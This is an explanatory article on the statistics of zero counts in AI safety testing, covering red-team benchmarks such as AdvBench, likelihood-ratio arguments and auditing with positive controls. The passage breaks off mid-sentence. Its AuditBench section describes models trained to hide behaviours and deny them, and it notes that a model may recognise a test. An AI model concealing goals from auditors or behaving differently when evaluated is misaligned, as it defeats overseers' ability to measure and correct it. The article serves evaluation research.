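# Zero counts of rare behaviours in AI safety evaluations

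## What a count of zero can mean

A zero count in AI safety testing means that the testers did not record the behaviour they were looking for in any of their trials. Developers and outside evaluators prompt a language model, or give it tasks to carry out with software tools, and count the answers that would help someone build a weapon, or the files that the model deleted without permission. The worst behaviours are usually rare, so the count is often zero, and the testers then have to decide how much weight to give the result. Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier, with new drugs and operations that had not yet harmed anybody, and much of the statistical advice comes from medicine.

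Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every 10,000 answers, and its developer samples 1,000 answers before release. The developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If users then get a million answers from the model, about 100 will be harmful. The developer may have run the test correctly, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a behaviour that rare.

A trial is the unit the testers count. In this example it is one sampled answer, but it can also be a prompt, an agent run (one attempt by a model to carry out a task with tools), or a whole red-team campaign, in which people or programs try for hours or days to provoke the behaviour. The choice of unit matters because a failed campaign of 5,000 messages counts as only one trial with no instances if the question is how often campaigns succeed. The rate, written $p$, is the share of trials that would show the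 behaviour in the long run under fixed conditions. Testers never see $p$, only the observed rate $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of instances in $n$ trials.

### Sampling, structural and detection zeros

The count of zero in the 1,000 answers above is a sampling zero, which means the behaviour is possible but happened not to occur in the developer's trials.

A zero is structural when the behaviour cannot occur under the stated conditions. A chat model without tools cannot delete files from a user's computer, so a test for file deletion will return zero however long it runs. The zero is no longer structural once someone connects the same model to a command line. Identifying a structural zero requires knowledge of the set-up, because the count alone cannot show that the behaviour was impossible.

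A detection zero arises when the behaviour occurs but the grader, monitor or reviewer misses it. For example, an agent might delete a log file halfway through a task and leave this out of its final summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary will record the run as clean.

The terms "structural" and "sampling" come from the statistics of count data, where their usage is slightly different. *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* illustrates them with a study of risky behaviour. People who are not at risk score structural zeros, while people who are at risk but did nothing risky during the study score sampling zeros. The paper also treats a zero as a sampling zero when someone did something risky but failed to report it. *Methodological Considerations in Longitudinal Analyses of Microbiome Data*, a review of methods for studying microbial communities,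 does much the same when microbes are too scarce for the instrument to detect. In safety tests, it is better to treat missed instances separately because they need a different remedy. More trials will eventually reveal a behaviour that the grader can detect but that hasn't yet occurred in testing, whereas a grader that cannot detect the behaviour will keep recording zeros, making the result look more convincing.

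### The chance of seeing nothing

If the rate is $p$, a single trial comes out clean with probability $1-p$. For independent trials these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all $n$ come out clean is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 0.905, which is the "nine times in ten" of the example.

Testers face the reverse problem. They know $n$, they have seen no instance, and they want to say something about $p$. The usual approach is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, one sets $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solves for $p$:

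$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the exact 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce at least one instance more than 95% of the time. The bound is one-sided, which suits a zero count because a rate cannot be below zero.

Taking logarithms of the equation gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p_{\text{upper}} \approx 3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval even when the count is zero, and its upper end is about $3.7/n$, so two reports of the same zero count can give different bounds and both be correct.

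For 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule of three gives 3%. For 1,000, they are 0.299% and 0.3%. The approximation is already tolerable at $n = 20$.

| Clean trials | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.02995% | 0.03% |
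| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

After 1,000 clean answers, the developer in the example can therefore claim that the rate of harmful answers is at most 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. The claim is correct, but this bound is thirty times the true rate of about 100 in a million. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take about 30,000 clean answers in a row, and a model with that rate would have only a one in twenty chance of producing them.

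The formula also serves for planning a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, for a behaviour with a rate of 1%, testers need 299 clean trials to hold the chance of false certification below 5%. (The same paper also treats zero results through likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the result is under two hypotheses.)

Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to the rule of three in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), and later writers usually credit them with it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) cites both their paper and a 1981 note by Louis, and reworks one of the 1983 examples. In the example, a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make an image clearer, is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report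 on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the known rate of the old agent. A new agent exactly as risky as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the report is very weak evidence of an improvement. Lowering the bound to the old agent's rate would take about 2,000 patients with no serious reactions.

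Surgeons made stronger claims on similar records. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. One report described the keyhole method as "the method of choice" for removing an appendix, which Eypasch and colleagues thought premature or even irresponsible on the basis of a single study. They also cautioned that a high bound from a small series does not mean the operation was more dangerous there.

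Few of these papers printed a bound, and part of the reason may be technical. Most introductory courses teach an interval that extends about two standard errors either side of the observed rate. When $k = 0$, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval collapses to a single point at zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in an emergency medicine journal, noted that the common approximate methods do not work for studies without adverse events, and that such studies often gave no interval.

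The upper bound is a worst case, and people often want a best guess too. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, point out that $k/n$ is a good estimate in general but is not useful to a decision-maker when $k$ is zero. They propose using $2/(5n)$ instead, which approximately minimises the largest expected error. After 1,000 clean answers, this gives 1 in 2,500. The formula seems reasonable for its intended use, comparing two hospital procedures, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still give 1,000 clean answers 37% of the time, and the estimate would then be less than half the true rate. The 95% bound also does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below it, since that claim would require a prior belief about the rate.

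### What the bound assumes

The calculation holds if the trials are independent, the rate is constant, the trials are run under the conditions the claim is about, and the testers detect every instance. AI evaluations can violate any of these assumptions.

Independence often fails because testers sample the same prompt repeatedly. Suppose a test collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts, for 1,000 in total. If the ten answers to a prompt always agree on whether to do the harmful thing, the test contains only 100 trials' worth of information, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. Real cases fall between full independence and full agreement. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, shows how much the bound can depend on what counts as one trial. The paper checked its evaluator for false positives on 20 components with no effect to find, and the evaluator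 wrongly admitted none, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. Counting each combination of component and test regime separately gives 0 of 54 and a bound of 5.4%, which the paper reports only as description. The lower bound would be valid only if a component's results were independent across regimes.

Even if the rate varies from prompt to prompt, the formula still bounds the average rate, provided the testers draw prompts at random from the population they care about and take one answer to each. But the average doesn't show how the misbehaviour is spread across prompts. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could belong to a model that very occasionally misbehaves on any prompt, or to one that misbehaves every time on one prompt in 10,000. In the second case, a user who finds that prompt can repeat it at will.

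The requirement about conditions is the hardest to check, and a larger sample does not help with it. If a company's safety staff write all the test prompts in English, as single messages, a clean result bounds the rate for prompts like those but gives no direct evidence about long conversations in Korean. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* similarly states that its bound gives no guarantee for kinds of component that the test did not include. Missed detections also raise the bound, which doubles if the grader catches only half of the real instances.

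### Where the bias comes in

The observed rate is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, even though some of those repetitions give zero. If 1,000 developers each ran the test from the opening example, about 905 would report zero. About 90 would find one harmful answer and report a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the remaining four or five would find two or more. Altogether they would find about 100 harmful answers in a million, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

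So the average is right, but no single developer comes close, since 905 report too low a rate and the other 95 report one at least ten times too high. They could not have done better with 1,000 answers each, because the smallest rate above zero that such a test can give is 1 in 1,000. Pooling all the results would fix this. Conclusions become biased when people interpret one result alone, especially when they take a count of zero to mean that the behaviour never occurs.

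*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the best-known warning against that habit. It concerns clinical trials that find no statistically significant difference between treatments. That is a wider problem than zero counts, but the mistake is the same. One example is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were necessary. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference its designers cared about. It found no significant difference, and the investigators called the treatments equally effective, although the data allowed for a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Another example is a set of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five reached significance, but the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland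 say that the lack of significance in most of the single trials long delayed recognition of the treatment's value.

Using a literal zero in a further calculation can be even worse. Winkler and colleagues describe an experimental blood test for rare metabolic disorders in newborns. After about 13,000 correct negatives, the test gave its first positive, for the daughter of one of the three researchers. If the false-positive rate is assumed to be zero because no false positive had been seen, the child certainly has the disorder. The disorder affects one child in 250,000, and replacing the zero with the rule-of-three bound lowers the probability that she has it to below 2%. Winkler and colleagues do not recommend using the bound as an estimate either, because it is deliberately high and so makes the disorder seem less likely than it should. Their own estimate of the probability, which draws on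 what experts knew about the test beforehand, is about 5%.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmark reports give an "observed rate" with a confidence interval, and use the word "probability" only for estimates calibrated against real use. This change of wording would help a little.

Wording does not help when zero is the pass mark. Suppose a developer will release any model that gives no harmful answer in 1,000 tries. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes about 90% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 passes about 37% of the time. Every model that passes has an observed rate of zero, so the observed rate for a released model is either too low or exactly right. The high results that would have offset the low ones belong to models the developer held back. Retesting makes this worse. If the developer responds to each failure with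 an ineffective fix and tests again on fresh samples, the model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 75% chance of passing within three attempts.

A pass mark can apply to the upper bound instead of the count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* set a 20% tolerance for false positives before the test. Its result of 0 out of 20 passed because the upper bound was 13.9%, but it would have failed with a 10% tolerance.

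## Zero harmful answers in a 520-prompt benchmark

AdvBench is a public list of 520 short requests for harmful help that developers use to test whether a language model refuses. The list comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes a set of 500 such instructions and aims to find a single attack string that makes a model comply with as many of them as possible. According to the paper, most models with safety training already refuse these requests when asked directly. Some later tests leave out the attack. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, sends the 520 requests word for word, so it measures how often a model complies when asked directly.

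Suppose a model refuses all 520 prompts in a benchmark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur of the research lab at APIsec, a security company, works out what that result establishes. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so the figures are easy to check.

### What 520 refusals rule out

The exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate after 520 clean trials is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur calls the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answer in the test the false-certification probability. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, it is $0.999^{520}$, or 59.4%. At a rate of 1% it is only 0.5%, so a clean AdvBench run is good evidence against a rate that high. At 0.01% it is 94.9%, so a clean run is almost no evidence against that rate.

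These figures treat the 520 prompts as independent trials of the same behaviour, but similarly worded prompts provide less information than independent ones. The prompts also cover several themes, so a claim about one kind of harm rests on fewer trials. If 50 prompts were about weapons, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers to them would be 5.8%.

### How far a clean result should move belief

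A likelihood ratio turns the same result into a change of belief. Suppose the testers are choosing between two possibilities. Either the model is risky and gives harmful answers at a rate $p_u$, or it is safer and does so at a lower rate $p_s$. Dividing the chance of $n$ clean answers from the risky model by the chance of $n$ clean answers from the safer one gives

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

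The testers multiply their earlier odds that the model is risky by $\Lambda_0$ to get their new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the safer model.

Kaur sets the safer model's rate of harmful answers at half the risky model's, on the grounds that safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the risky model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and the safer one 77.1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of risky to safer is 0.77. If testers initially thought the two models equally likely, the probability that they have the risky one falls from 50% to about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to about 7%. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the probability stays just above 49%.

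The formula can also be solved for $n$. If $\tau$ is the likelihood ratio the testers want to reach and $r = p_s/p_u$, they need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{\ln(1-p_s)-\ln(1-p_u)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{(1-r)\,p_u}$$

clean answers. The table gives Kaur's results for $r = 0.5$, and the formulas reproduce every entry.

| What the clean result should achieve | Risky rate 1% | Risky rate 0.1% | Risky rate 0.01% |
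|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench has enough prompts for the first three rows at a rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%. When a behaviour is ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times larger.

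### The evidential ceiling and the boundary

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of risk have separate ceilings, because a test may be much better at producing one than the other. A clean run that uses the whole budget is the most reassuring result a benchmark can produce, so the benchmark's ceiling for safety is the value of $\Lambda_0$ at the largest $n$ the budget allows. Scoring the same answers again or combining the scores differently cannot raise the ceiling, because processing the answers adds no information about the model that produced them.

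Once the budget is fixed, some rates are too low for any clean run to be informative. If $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of trials the developer can afford, the boundary lies at

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{(1-r)\,N_{\max}}.$$

With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean run can halve the odds only if the risky rate is above about 1 in 72,000, and can cut them tenfold only if the rate is above about 1 in 22,000. For a category of harm below the boundary, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The preprint does not say that any real category is below the boundary. The rates at which models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are contested and mostly unmeasured.

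Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 trials rather than deriving it from the cost of running tests. A developer who could run a million trials would have a boundary ten times lower. The trials would have to be roughly independent, though, so sampling the same 520 prompts 2,000 times each would not be enough.

Which side of the boundary a category falls on also depends on the grader, because $p$ is the rate of whatever the grader counts. Suppose a model gives complete instructions for a weapon once in 100,000 answers and partial instructions once in 5,000. The category is below the boundary if the grader flags only complete instructions, but well above it if the grader flags both. Kaur thinks a more sensitive grader is the only way to move a category across the boundary without a larger budget or a different kind of test.

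### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Suppose instead that the model gives one harmful answer in the 520. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For rates of 0.1% and 0.05% this is 1.54, so the harmful answer raises the odds of the risky model by a factor of 1.54, whereas a clean run would have lowered them by a factor of 1.30. The failure is the stronger evidence. At higher rates the order reverses, because a clean run becomes more surprising. The two are equally strong at the crossing rate,

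$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which for 520 prompts is 0.133%, or 1 in 750. Kaur makes much of this result, and reports that at a rate of 1% a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

The comparison is less striking than it sounds. One harmful answer and none both favour the safer model, so the figure of 1.4 amounts to saying that no failures are better than one. At a rate of 1%, the risky model should give about five harmful answers in 520 and the safer one between two and three. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected from either model, so it favours the safer one by a factor of 6.8, compared with 13.7 for no harmful answers. Kaur points out that one failure becomes evidence of safety when the rate is more than twice the crossing rate.

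The claim is more meaningful for rates between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375, where a clean run is stronger evidence than one harmful answer, although neither is strong evidence. At 1 in 500, for instance, a clean run favours the safer model by a factor of 1.68, while one harmful answer favours the risky model by a factor of 1.19.

A harmful answer can also settle whether the model is able to produce one at all, which a clean run cannot do. If a procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a harmful capability that the model lacks, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds of the capability by 100. A clean run barely changes them, since a capable model that seldom misbehaves would usually pass too. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, goes further and says that current red-teaming of language models can prove that a weakness exists but cannot give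 quantifiable results about risk. Kaur's calculations are a fair reply to the second claim, because a clean run does give an upper limit on the rate for prompts like those in the test, though the limit is often too high to be very useful.

### Changing the assumed ratio

All the likelihood ratios so far assume that the safer model misbehaves half as often as the risky one, which is an odd standard for safety. When the risky rate is 1%, the "safer" model still gives one harmful answer in 200 and would pass AdvBench only 7% of the time. A developer would more naturally ask whether the safer model's rate is a tenth of the risky model's, or zero.

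The next table repeats the calculation with ratios of 0.1 and 0. Its second, third and fourth columns use a risky rate of 0.1%. The boundary is for halving the odds with 100,000 trials, and the crossing rate is for 520 prompts.

| Safer rate divided by risky rate | 520 clean answers favour the safer model by | One harmful answer in 520 favours the risky model by | Clean answers needed to cut the odds tenfold | Boundary | Crossing rate |
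|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 4,602 | 1 in 72,000 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 6.3 | 2,558 | 1 in 130,000 | 0.25% |
| 0 | 1.68 | no limit | 2,302 | 1 in 144,000 | none |

The conclusion about rare harms holds even if the safer model never misbehaves. In that case, 520 clean answers shift the odds by a factor of only 1.68, and the boundary moves by no more than a factor of two. For common harms, assuming that the safer model's harm rate is half the risky model's can understate the evidence from a clean run. If the risky model's rate is 1%, a clean run favours the safer model by a factor of 13.7 when the safer model's rate is half as high, 111 when it is a tenth as high and 186 when it is zero.

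The comparison between a clean run and a failure depends more on the ratio between the two models' rates of harmful answers. At a ratio of 0.5, the safer model gives harmful answers half as often, so one harmful answer counts against the tested model being the safer one by at most a factor of two. At a ratio of 0.1, the limit is ten. At a ratio of 0, there is no crossing rate, because one harmful answer disproves the hypothesis that the model never gives them, provided the grader has not made a mistake. A clean run can therefore outweigh a failure only when both models being compared sometimes give harmful answers.

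Rates that are closer together are much harder to tell apart. To halve the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.09% rate, the testers would need 6,925 clean answers, five times as many as when the alternative is 0.05%.

### How much evidence is enough

The target $\tau$ should depend on what is at stake, and Kaur derives it from the costs of the two possible mistakes. One is to release a risky model and the other is to delay a safe one. Let $L$ be the cost of the first divided by the cost of the second. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds that the model is risky, after the test, are no higher than $1/L$. Those odds are the prior odds $O_0$ multiplied by $\Lambda_0$, so the clean run has to reach

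$$\tau = \frac{1}{L \times O_0}.$$

Suppose a regulator considers a wrong release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds that the model is risky. The target is then 0.01, which requires 915 clean answers at a risky rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1% (last row of the first table). If the regulator had instead started with a 10% chance that the model was risky, 4,813 clean answers would be enough at 0.1%.

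The required number of prompts grows with the logarithm of how bad a wrong release is relative to a delay, so it is less sensitive to that ratio than to the risky rate. If a wrong release were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the requirement at a risky rate of 0.1% would double to 18,407 prompts. A risky rate ten times lower would multiply the requirement by ten.

The rule assigns no penalty to releasing the safer model. This is hard to justify at a ratio of 0.5, because the safer model then does half as much harm as the risky one, and a wrong release is supposed to be a catastrophe. It is more reasonable at a ratio of 0.1 or 0.

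### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applies these standards to eight widely used suites without collecting new model answers. For each suite, Kaur considers what a result from its number of prompts could show at various assumed harm rates. The suites discussed by name are XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and the Chinese subset of SafetyBench (2,100).

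A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of giving none on a test of 299 prompts, and seven of the eight benchmarks are at least that long. None is long enough to keep the chance below 5% for a model with a rate of 0.1%. Such a model would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, and a 12% chance on a test of 2,100 prompts.

Kaur's claim that current benchmarks are short by "three orders of magnitude" for rare harms is true only for rates of around 1 in 100,000 combined with a demanding standard of evidence. For a rate of 0.01%, AdvBench is 27 times too small to halve the odds and 177 times too small to cut them a hundredfold.

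The suites are worse for comparing two models, such as a model before and after safety training. If the training halves the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement, according to Kaur's simulations. Each model would have to answer about 3,679 prompts for an 80% chance. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to show that a model's rate is probably below 1% but too small to show that the model has improved.

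Two of the five named suites do not count harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that show whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes them because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim. AdvBench is the largest of the other three. Kaur also compared its prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that they differ measurably from ordinary use, which is a separate problem from size.

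### Tests that tell safe and unsafe models apart

A single benchmark prompt is weak evidence because the risky and the safer model nearly always respond to it in the same way. A better procedure would provoke the risky model often and the safe one seldom. Kaur writes $q_1$ for the probability that a procedure finds harm in a risky model and $q_0$ for the probability that it finds harm in a safe one. The likelihood ratio after $n$ clean trials becomes

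$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to AdvBench-style prompts to lower the odds as much. A second failed campaign brings the factor to 81, provided that a different operator runs it without using what the first one learned.

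A high success rate against risky models is not enough. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures lower them by 7.6, still less than a single failure of the better campaign. If it succeeds equally often against both, a failure carries no information. Attack success rates, which developers often publish, do not separate these cases. (A caption in Kaur's preprint puts the difference in evidence between the two kinds of campaign at two orders of magnitude, but on the preprint's own figures it is about a factor of five per campaign.)

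AdvBench without attacks is also a weak test of how well a model resists them. Strongly and weakly defended models both tend to refuse the plain requests, so a count of zero harmful answers hardly distinguishes between them.

To estimate $q_1$, testers run the procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the harmful behaviour or capability, and record how often they find the problem. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate, and includes both $q_1$ and $q_0$ in a proposed reporting template. The estimate can still be misleading if the model under test recognises the test and the control does not.

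Drug developers already work this way when they test whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. The dangerous arrhythmia is too rare to show up reliably in trials, so they measure the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram that some dangerous drugs lengthen. *The thorough QT/QTc study* (Darpo, 2010) describes the standard trial, which includes a placebo and a positive control and is large enough to exclude a lengthening of more than 10 milliseconds. If the trial failed to detect the positive control's effect, finding no effect from the new drug would be little evidence that it had none.

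In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on an automated tool for testing model behaviour. They instructed models to show one of ten odd behaviours, hid the instruction from the models that ran and judged the test, and collected 50 conversations for each behaviour. They did the same with ordinary models. The tool separated the two groups for every behaviour except self-promotion, which the ordinary models showed about as often as the instructed ones. The results also depended on which model conducted the conversations. GPT-5 barely brought out growing cheerfulness during a conversation, which other models provoked easily.

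Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used harder controls in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. For the models with the most resistant training, the average across tools was 22.2%.

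If $q_1$ were 35.5% and there were no false alarms, six failed runs would cut the odds of a hidden behaviour more than tenfold. At 22.2%, it would take ten runs. Both calculations are too favourable to the investigator, because Sheshadri and colleagues used a classifier that had been given the right answer to pick it out of the ten guesses, which nobody could do in a real audit.

The average also hides large differences between behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but for one set of training methods it found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If the model under test had a behaviour as hard to find as the second, six runs would all miss it about 68% of the time. With a tool that had an auxiliary model write the openings of the target's answers and returned a batch of the results, the investigator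 found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs. At these rates, one failed run with the tool would be stronger evidence that the behaviour is absent than forty failed runs without it.

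## Zero failures in flight software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers faced the limits of failure-free tests decades before AI developers did. US guidance for airliners set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this limit reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But testing cannot confirm that software meets the limit, because by the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours, or more than 300,000 years on a single computer.

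*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time for a slightly stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

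Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing was more practical for software that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second, but flight controls already receive inputs at about that rate in normal use.

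The airliner limit did not apply to software faults. The industry's software standard gave no failure rate either, because its drafters concluded that no available method could establish one with enough confidence. It recommended good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this gave far less assurance than was needed. Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs catches every failure.

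### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with almost no prior opinion should expect after a test without failures. Their answer is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test. The analyst then multiplies the prior at each rate by the probability of the test result at that rate, and rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, which describes how likely each rate seems after the test.

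Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of getting through $t_0$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. If the prior treats all values of $\lambda$ alike, the posterior is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of getting through a further $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$ averaged over that posterior:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

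When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10,000. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure before the system had an even chance of running for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to low failure rates, raises the chance of lasting as long again without failure from 50% to 71%. This would reduce the testing needed from a billion hours to 333 million, which is still about 38,000 years.

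### The 275 million miles

Driverless cars raised the same problem on public roads. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. With each mile as a trial, the 95% calculation is

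$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Even if the cars caused deaths at half the human rate, they would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by covering it without a death.

One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and ten deaths to about 1.56 billion. These figures use the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for deriving requirements of billions of miles from the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for so few crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated exactly.

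By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of RAND's figure. It still could not make the claim RAND had in mind, because its published tables group deaths with serious injuries, and its record includes deaths if every crash involving one of its cars counts. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of who was at fault.

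The comparison has other weaknesses. The national rate covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures are for city streets, and Waymo advises against using a national benchmark. Waymo also changed its software as the miles accumulated. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix might do. Miles driven on an old version are therefore weaker evidence about the current one.

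Serious crashes are common enough to give a clearer answer. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. All three were in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reports zero for the other three cities, a 100% reduction, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly among them. The table shows the expected crashes, the chances and the bounds, calculated from Waymo's mileages and its rounded rates for human drivers.

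| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | under 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 2.8% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The zero count in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, but the zero count in Atlanta is compatible with their having 50% more.

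Researchers outside the company have also found fewer injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found that the driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, but this assumes that whatever helps driverless cars avoid ordinary crashes also helps them avoid fatal ones.

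### Estimates after 1,000 clean trials

A Bayesian analysis also gives a single best estimate of the rate, once the analyst has chosen a prior. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the estimated chance that the next one fails is

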